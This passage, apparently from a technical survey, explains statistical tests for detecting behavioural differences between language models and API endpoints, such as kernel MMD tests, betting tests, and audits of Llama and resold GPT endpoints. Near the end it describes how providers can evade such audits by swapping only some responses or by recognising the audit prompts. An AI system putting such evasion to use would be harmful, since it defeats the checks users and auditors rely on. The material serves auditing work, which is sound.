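An unpaired analysis ignores the covariance between the two models' scores. When both models find the same prompts hard, this covariance is positive, and pairing removes the variation due to prompt difficulty. In the five-prompt example, the standard error of the average difference is 18.2 points without pairing and 0.7 with it. Real scores rarely agree so closely, but if both models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing still halves the variance of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired analysis in general because it improves power without new data.

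### Settings to hold fixed

P and Q include everything behind the interface, so a tester who wants to compare only the weights has to match the system prompt and every other setting. An auditor of a whole service can match only the settings that users control.

Both models need the same temperature because it changes the probability of every token. Miller advises against lowering it for both models to reduce noise, as some testers do. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so its expected score on each question becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no lower than with a single response per question at the original temperature. The test also then compares the models at temperature zero,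 which may not be how anyone uses them.

The length limit matters because a grader may end up comparing one system's finished response with another's cut-off one. Reasoning settings can matter even more. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can write out its reasoning before answering, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful. The comparison model was trained the same way, but only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the share of desired answers to the self-interest questions was 1.2 points lower after the harmful training, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30.4 points lower. The same two models can look nearly alike or very different depending on the reasoning setting, so a test result holds only for the settings used in the test.

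Dates and hardware are harder to control. If P answers on Monday and Q on Tuesday, a server update overnight will look like a difference between the models. Alternating queries between P and Q spreads such changes over both. A tester who runs the models should use the same numerical precision for both, and preferably the same server. Kaplan usually served the models side by side but took some readings on separate server instances. The unmodified model's readings varied by up to about 3 points between instances, so Kaplan warns against interpreting differences of that size in those comparisons.

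### Comparing a model with itself

The tester can check the procedure by running it on a single model under both labels. The true difference is then zero, so the test should reject at a rate of about α. More frequent rejections suggest a fault, such as a shuffle that doesn't match the design, grading standards that change, or a service that reuses stored answers, which makes repeated responses dependent.

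Kaplan had every model version answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. On the self-interest questions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons. On two other groups of questions, the interval excluded zero in 1 of 40 and 0 of 40. These counts fit a false-positive rate of 5%, but 40 comparisons are a weak check, because a procedure with a true rate of 10% would produce two or fewer false positives 22% of the time.

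The self-comparison has to closely match the setup of the real comparison. If the tester compares P with Q across two servers but P with itself on one server, the control won't measure the variation between servers.

A tester can also compare the difference between two models' responses with the variation among one model's responses to the same prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) does this with a method called distribution-based perturbation analysis. The tester collects k responses to one prompt from a baseline system, then k more after changing either the prompt or the model. An embedding model converts each response into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the responses are.

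The method compares two sets of similarities. The first contains the similarity between every pair of baseline responses and shows how much the baseline varies by chance. The second contains the similarity between each baseline response and each response from the changed system. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric, bounded relative of the KL divergence) between the two sets. To get a p-value, the tester repeatedly shuffles the 2k responses between the baseline and changed groups and recalculates all the similarities each time. Shuffling the similarities directly would be wrong because each response appears in many pairs, so the similarities are not independent.

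The statistic is above zero even when nothing has changed, because two finite collections almost never match exactly. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a medical question. Telling the model to act as a doctor gave a divergence of 0.22, which was not significant, while telling it to act as a comedian gave 0.32 (p < 0.001). Someone who did not know how much GPT-4's answers vary when the prompt stays the same might mistake 0.22 for a sizeable effect.

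In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and compared several models with GPT-4. Only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly. The other models may still respond differently from GPT-4, because the result depends on the number of responses and on the embedding. Rauba and colleagues report that p-values and effect sizes are sensitive to the choice of embedding model.

A test can also miss a difference between models if it only compares similarities among baseline answers with similarities between baseline answers and the other model's. Suppose the baseline answers yes or no with equal probability, and the other model always answers yes. Two baseline answers match half the time, and so do a baseline answer and one from the other model, so the two sets of similarities have the same distribution. The squared MMD also counts matches among the other model's answers.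 With the exact-match kernel, it equals 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so a test based on it can detect the difference.

### Allowing small differences

A test of exact equality can also flag harmless differences, so Richter, He and colleagues (2024) allow a tolerance in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They score each response from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity. Their null hypothesis is that the distance between the two models' score distributions is at most ε, which the auditor chooses. Setting ε to zero tests whether the score distributions are equal.

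The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. It starts with a wealth of 1 and sends each prompt to both models. If b_P and b_Q are the resulting scores, the wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b_P) − φ(b_Q)) / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts to make the wealth grow. Its outputs stay below ½ in absolute value, which keeps the multiplier positive. The distance in the null hypothesis is the largest average gap φ(b_P) − φ(b_Q) that any such network can achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the bettor cannot expect to profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. At α = 0.05, the test rejects when the wealth reaches 20, and the auditor can check after every prompt without raising the false-positive rate.

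If φ(b_P) − φ(b_Q) were 0.2 on every prompt, the wealth would pass 20 after 17 prompts with ε = 0 and after 37 with ε = 0.1. If the difference were 0.1 on every prompt, the wealth would never grow with ε = 0.1.

Richter and colleagues first tested exact equality. They fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. For Llama-3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself using new random seeds, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%, though they did only 24 runs per model.

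To choose a tolerance ε, they measured how far Llama-3's toxicity scores moved when only the sampling settings changed, including a rise in temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, and got a distance of 0.0038. At this tolerance, the test detected all five versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. Detection became less frequent as ε approached each version's estimated distance from the original. In two settings where ε was above the estimated distance, the test still rejected in 3 of 24 runs. If the true rejection rate were 5%, three or more rejections would occur about 12% of the time, so this could be chance. But the distance estimates are also uncertain, because for some models they kept rising as the network received more training data.

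The choice of ε can decide the result. For translation, the team set ε to the distance between a model's scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, that distance was about 0.007, and the test distinguished the model from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 samples. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the distance was 0.06, and the test found no difference from the larger Aya-23-35B in any of ten runs, although Aya's average translation score was 0.123, against 0.079 for Llama-3 without examples.

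That failure to reject does not establish that the two models differ by less than the tolerance. To support a claim of similarity, the tester has to reject the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance. The tester can do this by checking that a confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerated range. The 1.2-point drop that Kaplan measured with reasoning on has a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4 points, which is inside a range of ±5 points. This supports similarity on that score with reasoning on, but Kaplan did not fix the range before taking the measurements.

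The test by Richter and colleagues pools over prompts. The network φ receives each score without its prompt, and the null hypothesis concerns the overall distribution of scores. If the differences cancel across prompts, as they do for the two prime questions, the wealth does not tend to grow, even with ε = 0. A rejection at ε = 0 is still evidence of a conditional difference, because both models receive the same prompts. Giving φ the prompt as well as the score would make the test conditional. The betting argument would still hold at ε = 0, since two models with equal conditional distributions have an expected gap of zero at every prompt.

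## A kernel test with repeated responses to each prompt

A kernel test can compare whole responses and keep track of which prompt each one answered, whereas the betting test of Richter and colleagues scores each response for one behaviour and ignores the prompt. Gao and colleagues presented a kernel test of this kind, called Model Equality Testing, at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025.

### From samples to a p-value

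The tester chooses n prompts, a distribution π over them and a maximum response length L. For each model, the tester draws N prompts from π with replacement and collects one response to each draw. With N = 250 and n = 25, each model answers each prompt ten times on average. The null hypothesis is that π(x)P(y|x) = π(x)Q(y|x) for every prompt x and response y. Because π is the same for both models, this is the conditional null hypothesis of the previous section.

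The test statistic is an estimate of the squared MMD between the two sets of prompt–response pairs, with the kernel

k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = 1{x = x′} · k̃(y, y′)

The first factor is an exact-match prompt kernel, which is 1 if the prompts are identical and 0 otherwise. The second factor, k̃, is the response kernel. Their product is zero for responses to different prompts, however alike the responses are. If 25 prompts are equally likely, only about one pair in 25 contributes to the statistic.

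Two independent draws from π both produce prompt x with probability π(x)². The average similarity between two prompt–response pairs from model P is therefore

Σ_x π(x)² E[k̃(Y, Y′) | x]

and the averages for model Q and for mixed pairs have the same form. Putting all three into the formula for the squared MMD and collecting the terms for each prompt gives

MMD²(πP, πQ) = Σ_x π(x)² MMD²(P(·|x), Q(·|x))

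None of these terms can be negative, so differences on separate prompts cannot cancel out. For the two prime questions, the squared MMD with an exact-match response kernel was 1.28 on each. Each question has probability ½, so the joint value is ¼ × 1.28 + ¼ × 1.28 = 0.64, while the pooled value is 0.

For n equally likely prompts, every weight is 1/n², so the joint value is the average conditional value divided by n, here 1.28/2. Gao and colleagues omit this division and write the joint value as the average itself. For equally likely prompts, the omission does not affect p-values, because it multiplies the observed and shuffled statistics by the same constant. When the probabilities are unequal, each prompt is weighted by its squared probability, so a prompt that is nine times as likely as another counts 81 times as much. Dividing the kernel by π(x) gives the true average.

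To get a p-value, a tester with plenty of responses from the reference model can repeatedly draw both samples from that model and see how large the statistic gets by chance. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times for their main results. A tester can also use the whole-pair shuffle described in the previous section, which needs no extra responses and gave similar power on the two models Gao and colleagues checked.

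Both procedures use the simple proportion b/B as the p-value, contrary to the advice in the first section. This does little harm here because the test rejects only when the proportion is strictly below α. With 1,000 shuffles and α = 0.05, it rejects only if at most 49 shuffled statistics reach the observed one. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of this is at most 50/1,001.

### Three response kernels

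The response kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Gao and colleagues compare three main candidates:

- The one-hot kernel is the exact-match response kernel used in the example above.
- The all-substrings kernel takes every possible string of up to L tokens, multiplies its number of occurrences in one response by its number in the other, and adds up the products.
- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both responses have the same token. A special token fills short responses up to length L, so two responses that both stop early also match at the end.

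The table compares three responses with "the cat sat down", treating each word as a token.

| Second response | One-hot | All-substrings | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat down | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| the cat sat still | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| so the cat sat | 0 | 6 | 0 |

One extra word at the start reduces the Hamming similarity to zero, although the responses share a three-word phrase. The all-substrings kernel detects the phrase, but it is so slow to compute that Gao and colleagues ran 20 simulations with it instead of 100.

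The one-hot and all-substrings kernels are characteristic, but the Hamming kernel is not. For a single prompt x, the squared MMD with the Hamming kernel is

Σ_i Σ_v (P(Y_i = v | x) − Q(Y_i = v | x))²

where i runs over positions and v over tokens. It depends only on how often each token appears at each position. It therefore misses any difference that lies purely in how tokens combine, as in the earlier example of AA or BB against AB or BA.

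In small samples the Hamming kernel can still be more powerful than the one-hot kernel, because there are so many possible responses that two long ones are seldom identical. With 25 prompts, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and responses of 50 tokens, there are more than 10²⁵⁶ possible prompt–response pairs. If no two responses to the same prompt are identical, the one-hot statistic is zero for the true labels and for every shuffle, so the p-value is 1.

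Suppose a response has 50 tokens, and model P picks each one independently from two equally likely options, while model Q picks the first option with probability 0.7. The one-hot squared MMD is then 0.58⁵⁰ − 0.5⁵⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹², and no sample of practical size would contain two identical responses. The Hamming squared MMD is 50 × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 4. With only ten responses per model to a single prompt, the Hamming estimate has a standard deviation of about 1 when both models equal P, so a value of 4 stands out from chance variation.

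In the same example, drawing the prompts separately for each model adds noise. By chance, one model may have 14 responses to a prompt and the other 7, so the two samples differ even if the models are equal. With 25 such prompts and 250 responses per model, these uneven counts make the standard deviation of the statistic about seven times as large as with exactly ten responses per model to every prompt. A tester who can query both models can avoid this noise by collecting the same number of responses to each prompt from both, averaging the per-prompt estimates of squared MMD and shuffling labels within prompts.

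### Power against known changes

Gao and colleagues first tested changes they had made themselves. They assembled ten sets of 25 prompts. Each prompt contained a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages, and the models continued it for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The reference model stored each weight at full precision, in 32 bits. The altered versions used 16, 8 or 4 bits, or added a watermark, which raises the probability of certain tokens so that software can recognize the text later.

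With ten responses per prompt on average and α = 0.05, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across these changes, higher than the other kernels or two standard tests that count identical responses. Its advantage grew as responses lengthened from 5 to 50 tokens, because the counting tests lost most of their power while the Hamming test lost much less.

They also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into another. It should handle inserted words better, but it detected the changes to Llama-3 8B only 14–16% of the time. The kernel is exp(−distance), so two responses ten edits apart have a similarity of about 0.00005. It therefore behaves almost like the one-hot kernel on long responses.

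The median doesn't show the large differences between models. The table gives the rejection rates of the Hamming test, including the rate when Gao and colleagues compared each model with itself.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
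| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test had little power to detect 16-bit weights, and its power rose only slowly with more responses. Other tests eventually detected this change every time, which suggests that the two precisions differ in ways the Hamming kernel barely captures because it cannot separate all distributions.

The test easily detected changes in temperature, rejecting at least 97% of the time when one copy of a model ran at temperature 1 and the other at 0.5 or 1.5. In the fine-tuning experiment described in the first section, power rose sooner when the training data came from Wikipedia, as the test prompts did, than when it consisted of code.

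Different models are harder to compare because their token vocabularies differ, so Gao and colleagues compared responses character by character. In simulations with 13 models, the test always detected when one model replaced another, except within the Llama family. With Llama-3.1 8B as the reference, it detected a switch to Llama-3.1 70B 75% of the time.

Comparing characters reduced the test's power to detect subtler changes. For Llama-3 8B, the detection rate fell from 100% to 62% for the watermark, from 93% to 38% for 4-bit weights, and from 79% to 30% for 8-bit weights. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to the larger number of possible responses. A word one letter longer also shifts every later character out of position. With 50 responses per prompt instead of ten, all three rates were at least 96%.

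The statistic also estimates how far apart two models are. With 100 responses per prompt, Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family tended to be closer than models of the same size. They suggest that training data shapes a model's responses more than its scale does.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the tester the reference model's probabilities for the observed responses. The best tests using these probabilities had more power than the two-sample tests when there were fewer than about 1,000 responses, but less when there were more. The full calculation would need the probability of every possible response, and they think leaving out the unobserved ones biased the results. A later section covers a rank test designed for testers who have the reference model's probabilities.

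The Hamming test misses very small changes. Chauvin and colleagues ran it with the same number and length of responses in their 2025 comparison of detection methods. When they pruned models by setting some weights to zero, the test reached an AUC of 0.9 only once half the weights had been removed. Their log-probability method reached that level with about a thousandth of the weights removed.

### The audit of Llama endpoints

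An auditor of commercial endpoints has to decide which differences to tolerate. Gao and colleagues accepted two versions of Meta's published weights, the full-precision version P₁ and the 16-bit version P₂. Their null hypothesis was that the endpoint Q equals P₁ or P₂, which statisticians call a composite null hypothesis. They compared Q with each version and rejected only if both p-values, p₁ and p₂, were below α. If Q equals P₁, then

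Pr(p₁ < α and p₂ < α) ≤ Pr(p₁ < α) ≤ α

and the same argument applies if Q equals P₂. The auditor therefore needs no correction for running two tests. The drawback is lower power, because an altered model has to differ detectably from both versions.

The researchers queried the 31 endpoints, from nine providers, in July and August 2024. They tested four Llama models on the Wikipedia task, and the two smaller models also on 20 programming problems from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 20 instructions from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues. They set α to 0.01, or a third of that for models with three prompt sets. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of these tests rejected the null hypothesis.

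The researchers also had to match the template that the serving software wraps around a user's text, because a mismatch could have made faithful endpoints look altered. The standard Llama-3.1 template inserts the current date. The prompt lengths that the APIs reported fit the older Llama-3 template instead, so the researchers used that one for their own copies.

The 11 flagged endpoints were all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Amazon's Llama-3 70B is a borderline case. Gao and colleagues tested it only on Wikipedia, and its rejection rate is below the cut-off in one of their tables (32%) and above it in another (58%).

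Perplexity's responses were unusually uniform. In one sample, its three continuations of a book citation all named the same publisher and year, while the reference model's continuations varied. Gao and colleagues suggest that Perplexity may have reused stored responses or implemented the temperature setting incorrectly.

Only Fireworks (caching) and Together (quantization) had disclosed changes that could alter responses, yet all four of Together's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together. The paper declares this and adds that the company did not see the results before publication.

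The tests were cheap even on the most expensive endpoint, where one sample of ten responses per prompt cost $0.14 for Wikipedia, $0.83 for HumanEval and $0.93 for UltraChat. On the cheapest endpoint, all three together cost less than $0.02. A verdict based on ten fresh samples would cost ten times as much.

To check whether the test could detect real differences, the researchers ran the same procedure on model versions they had altered themselves. The table shows how often the test rejected the null hypothesis.

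| Version | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit | 0% | 12% | 100% | 92% |
| Watermark | 12% | 45% | 50% | 6% |
| Full precision | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

A pass is therefore good evidence that a provider was not using this kind of 4-bit quantization, but almost no evidence about whether it was using an 8-bit version of one of the smaller models. The 6% in the last row is above the nominal 1%, so a modest rejection rate for a Llama-3.1 8B endpoint is weak evidence of a change.

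### A later audit of resold models

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, applied the test to models whose weights are mostly not public. They studied shadow APIs, services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the responses come from. They identified 17 of these services, which 187 research papers had used, and audited three in depth, using the official API as the reference.

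They tested up to eight models per service on four sets of prompts, running 66 tests at α = 0.05. Forty tests rejected the null hypothesis, compared with about three expected if every endpoint had been faithful. The three services had 19, 7 and 14 rejections out of 22 tests each.

The results also depended on the prompts. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three services on competition mathematics but failed at all three on two collections of harmful requests. On a separate benchmark of medical exam questions, its accuracy was about 37% at each service, compared with 84% through the official API.

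Because the true source of these responses is unknown, Zhang and colleagues also built six endpoints, three honest and three that secretly served another model. The test wrongly rejected the honest ones 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of the substitutions. Even when GLM-4-9B, a small open model, replaced GPT-5, the test missed 18%. In the earlier simulations it detected every swap between model families, though the models and prompts were different.

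### What a rejection means

A rejection does not identify the cause of the difference, which may lie outside the model. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) note that an endpoint's responses can change because of, for example, the choice of graphics processor, compiler optimizations or requests routed to misconfigured servers.

A rejection also doesn't show that the responses are worse. On HumanEval, where software can check the answers, Gao and colleagues compared the Hamming distance between versions with the absolute difference in their accuracy. The relationship was moderate (R² = 0.392, a correlation of about 0.63). Some of the mismatch arises because models can fail in different ways. Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B wrote faulty code and the 4-bit version wrote nonsense, so the distance between them was large even though both almost always failed.

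The results for Llama-3.1 8B show how differently the test and a benchmark can rank endpoints.

| Version of Llama-3.1 8B | HumanEval accuracy | Tests that rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, full precision | 67% | 10% |
| Reference, 16-bit | 39% | 2% |
| Azure | 72% | 29% |
| Fireworks | 68% | 100% |
| Amazon | 52% | 100% |
| Groq | 26% | 98% |
| Perplexity | 6% | 100% |

The test always flagged Fireworks, although Fireworks had almost the same accuracy as the full-precision reference. A researcher who needs to reproduce the original model's behaviour might have reason to avoid it, but a user who cares only about correct code would not.

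Gao and colleagues treated 16-bit precision as acceptable. Llama-3 8B scored 17% at both 16-bit and full precision, but Llama-3.1 8B scored 28 points lower at 16-bit than at full precision on these 20 problems. An endpoint that exactly matched this 16-bit version would still pass the audit, because the composite null hypothesis includes it. The auditor should therefore first check that the tolerated versions perform equally well on the task. For tasks without an automatic check, Gao and colleagues suggest reading the responses by hand when the distance is large.

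A provider can also make a substitution harder to detect by applying it only to some requests. If a random share ε of the responses comes from another model R, then Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, and on every prompt

MMD²(P, Q) = ε² MMD²(P, R)

If a provider replaces only a tenth of the responses, the squared distance is a hundredth of what it would be if the provider replaced them all. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reports that providers can evade detection by replacing only some responses. The repeated prompts are also easy to recognize, and a provider could send just those to the genuine model. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for their log-probability method.

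The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of kernel. For Llama-3 8B, the Hamming test detected 8-bit weights 11% of the time with English Wikipedia prompts and 100% of the time with French or Spanish ones. Gao and colleagues had expected open-ended tasks and mixed sets of prompts to make testing harder, but found no such pattern. An auditor can't easily predict which prompts will reveal a change, so the safest choice is a varied set that includes prompts from the intended use.

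With ten responses per prompt, the test's power increased as the number of prompts grew from 1 to 100. But each additional prompt needs its own repeated responses, because the exact-match prompt kernel never compares responses to different prompts. If each model has answered every prompt only once, there are no similarities within either model to compare with the similarities between models, so the test cannot detect any difference. Smooth prompt kernels, the subject of the next section, avoid this problem by also comparing responses to similar prompts.

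## Kernel measures that combine evidence across similar prompts

With 250 calls per model, a tester can send 25 prompts ten times each, as Gao and colleagues did on average, or 250 prompts once each. The second plan covers ten times as many prompts and, by Miller's variance formula, estimates an average score more precisely. But the exact-match kernel test cannot use data with only one response per prompt, so the tester needs a statistic that compares responses to different prompts.

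### One response per model to each prompt

Suppose each model gives one response to each prompt x_i, with y_i from model P and w_i from model Q. With an exact-match prompt kernel, swapping the two labels leaves the statistic unchanged, so the within-prompt shuffle always gives a p-value of 1.

Yes-or-no answers are a partial exception, although they require a different test. If a model answers yes to a question with probability p, two independent answers from it disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. Two models that disagree on nearly every question therefore cannot have the same answer distributions. This bound doesn't help with long free-text responses, which nearly always differ even when the same model wrote both.

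What the tester can check is whether the models differ in the same way on similar prompts. Let d_i = φ(y_i) − φ(w_i) be the difference between the features of the two responses to prompt x_i. For two prompts x_i and x_j, the inner product of these differences is

H_ij = k̃(y_i, y_j) + k̃(w_i, w_j) − k̃(y_i, w_j) − k̃(w_i, y_j)

The first two terms compare responses within a model, and the last two compare responses across models. Swapping the model labels on one of the two prompts reverses the sign of H_ij. If the models are equal, both signs are equally likely, so H_ij averages zero. If the models differ in the same way on both prompts, H_ij is positive on average.

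The test statistic adds up these products over all pairs of prompts and gives similar prompts more weight:

T = Σ_{i<j} κ(x_i, x_j) H_ij

Here κ is a smooth prompt kernel, which can take values between 0 and 1. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖e(x) − e(x′)‖² / (2ℓ²))

where e(x) is the vector that an embedding model assigns to the prompt. The bandwidth ℓ sets how far apart two prompts can be and still count as similar. A within-prompt shuffle changes only the signs of the products, so the tester can compute every H_ij once and run thousands of shuffles cheaply.

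Suppose a tester sends each model four medical prompts and four coding prompts, once each. P refuses all the medical prompts and answers all the coding ones, while Q does the opposite. If the tester scores each response only as a refusal or an answer, H_ij is 2 for two prompts on the same topic and −2 for prompts on different topics. The table uses all 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning the labels and assumes that prompts on the same topic have almost the same embedding.

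| Prompt kernel | Similarity within a topic | Similarity between topics | T | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth well below the distance between topics | 1 | 0 | 24 | 0.016 |
| Gaussian, median bandwidth | 1 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 0.30 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | −8 | 1 |

The third row uses the median heuristic, a popular default that sets ℓ to the median distance between observations. In this example, 16 of the 28 pairs of prompts contain one prompt from each topic, so the median is the distance between topics. The kernel therefore gives these pairs a similarity of exp(−½) = 0.61, which is high enough for the opposite differences on the two topics to largely cancel.

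### From prompt-by-prompt to pooled comparison

The same trade-off appears in the distributions themselves. Let μ_P(x) be the average features of P's responses to prompt x, and let δ(x) = μ_P(x) − μ_Q(x). The squared length ‖δ(x)‖² is the squared MMD for that prompt. If both models receive prompts from π, the squared MMD between their joint distributions is

MMD²(πP, πQ) = Σ_x Σ_x′ π(x) π(x′) κ(x, x′) ⟨δ(x), δ(x′)⟩

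An exact-match prompt kernel keeps only the terms with x = x′, which gives the sum from the previous section, with each prompt's squared MMD weighted by π(x)². A very narrow Gaussian kernel gives nearly the same value when the prompts have distinct embeddings. A constant kernel gives ‖Σ_x π(x)δ(x)‖², the squared MMD between the pooled responses.

For the two equally likely prime questions, on which P and Q usually give opposite answers, the joint value is 0.64 × (1 − κ), where κ is the kernel similarity of the two questions. The value is 0.64 when κ = 0 (unrelated questions) and falls to zero as κ rises to 1 (identical questions).

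### Conditional mean embeddings as regression

Another approach is to estimate δ(x) for every prompt and then measure how large it is. This requires μ_P(x), the conditional mean embedding, at prompts that P may have answered once or not at all. It can be estimated with a regression that predicts the average list of response features from the prompt, rather than a single number. For yes-or-no answers, this means predicting the probability of each answer.

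Moskvichev and colleagues use kernel ridge regression. With n responses from P, the estimate is a weighted sum of their features:

μ̂_P(x) = Σ_i β_i(x) φ(y_i), with β(x) = (K + λnI)⁻¹ κ_x

K is the n × n matrix of similarities between the prompts that P answered, I is the identity matrix, and κ_x lists the similarity of each of those prompts to x. A small regularisation parameter λ lets the estimate follow individual responses closely, and a large one smooths it more and shrinks it toward zero. The tester fits a second regression for Q and subtracts one estimate from the other. Computing the squared length of the difference requires only values of the response kernel.

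This flexibility requires a lot of computation and memory. For n prompts, inverting the matrix takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n², so ten times as many prompts need about a thousand times as much computation. Moskvichev and colleagues suggest approximating the similarity matrix for large datasets.

### Three levels of conditional MMD

Researchers have used conditional mean embeddings to define several distances. Moskvichev and colleagues group these as levels of the conditional MMD (CMMD), which differ in how much weight they give to common prompts.

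Level 1 is the average squared MMD over prompts:

CMMD₁² = E_{X∼π} ‖δ(X)‖²

Level 2 is the joint squared MMD of the previous formula:

CMMD₂² = E[κ(X, X′) ⟨δ(X), δ(X′)⟩]

where X and X′ are independent prompts from π.

Level 0 compares the two regression rules directly. Let C_P be the linear map, called the conditional mean operator, that turns the features of a prompt into P's average response features. With Δ = C_P − C_Q,

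CMMD₀² = ‖Δ‖²

This is the squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm, which for an ordinary matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The formula does not include the prompt distribution.

All three are cases of a single expression. Let C be the average over π of the outer product of a prompt's feature list with itself, and let σ_i and v_i be its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a direction in which prompts can vary, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly prompts from π occupy that direction. For any s ≥ 0,

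CMMD_s² = Tr(Δ*Δ Cˢ) = Σ_i σ_iˢ ‖Δv_i‖²

where Δ* is the adjoint of Δ (the transpose, for a real matrix). Raising s reduces the contribution of directions that few prompts occupy.

With an exact-match prompt kernel, each direction is a single prompt and its eigenvalue is π(x), so the formula becomes

CMMD_s² = Σ_x π(x)ˢ MMD²(P(·|x), Q(·|x))

The statistic of Gao and colleagues therefore estimates level 2. Suppose two models differ on only one prompt, which has probability 0.01, and the squared MMD on that prompt is 1. The squared CMMD is then 1 at level 0, 0.01 at level 1 and 0.0001 at level 2. An auditor looking for a hidden response to an unusual prompt may prefer level 0, while a developer interested in the effect on typical users may prefer level 1.

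The choice can also change which of several models looks closest to a reference. Moskvichev and colleagues give an example with two possible outputs and three inputs, which have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The reference produces the first output with probability 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on these inputs, respectively.

| Candidate model | Probability of the first output | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
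|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.0092 |
| B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.0026 |
| C | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

Model A is slightly wrong on every input and is the closest at level 0. Model B is the closest at level 1. Model C is far off on the rarest input but exactly right on the others, which makes it the closest at level 2.

If κ(x, x) = 1 for every prompt, as with the Gaussian and exact-match kernels, the squared values always have the order

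CMMD₂² ≤ CMMD₁² ≤ CMMD₀²

For other kernels, each step up multiplies the right-hand side of the inequality by E[κ(X, X)]. A tighter bound uses the largest eigenvalue, σ_max. For s ≥ s′, CMMD_s² is at most σ_max^(s−s′) times CMMD_s′². With n equally likely prompts and an exact-match kernel, σ_max is 1/n, and CMMD_s² at each level is exactly 1/n times its value at the level below.

These results require the conditional mean operators to exist, so the average response features must vary smoothly enough with the prompt for the chosen kernel. Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to check in practice. The response kernel must also be characteristic for any of the levels to equal zero only when the models are equal, and level 2 also requires the product of the two kernels to be characteristic.

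A higher level gives a smaller distance, but not necessarily a less powerful test, because the estimate of that distance may be less noisy.

### How the levels performed

For samples with the same prompt distribution, Moskvichev and colleagues use the whole-pair shuffle and refit both regressions after each shuffle. The false-positive rate stays at or below α regardless of the bias from regularisation, because the same bias affects the observed and shuffled statistics. When the samples share prompts, the within-prompt shuffle replaces the whole-pair shuffle. A later section describes a separate procedure for samples with different prompt distributions, along with a doubly robust estimator for such data.

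Moskvichev and colleagues' simulations mostly used 100 observations per sample, Gaussian kernels with the median heuristic, and λ = 0.1. No level was best in every simulation, and two experiments with a single numerical input show why.

In one experiment, the first model's average output follows sin(πx), and the second model's moves toward the line 3x − 0.5. This makes the second model's average lower than the first's for inputs below 0.5 and higher for inputs above it. Smoothing mixes these opposite differences, and power was highest at smoothing levels 0 and 0.5. In the other experiment, the second model's average moves toward a constant 0.5. Most inputs lie near the middle of the range, where this lowers the average by a similar amount, so combining neighbouring inputs strengthens the signal. Power was lowest at level 0, rose up to level 1.5, and then stayed steady.

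Adding input dimensions reduced power at every level, fastest at level 0 and slowest at level 2. Each added dimension also increased the output noise in that experiment, so dimension was not the only cause. Still, tests that use prompt embeddings may lose power too, because embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions.

The best level depends on the unknown difference between the models, so Moskvichev and colleagues also propose using part of the data to choose the level. For each candidate level, the tester computes how far the statistic exceeds its estimated rejection threshold, divides by the standard deviation of the shuffled statistics, and picks the level with the largest result. The test then uses only the remaining data, so the false-positive rate stays valid. When 20% of the data was reserved for the choice, this method had less power than always using level 0 in one experiment and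 little advantage over a random choice in another.

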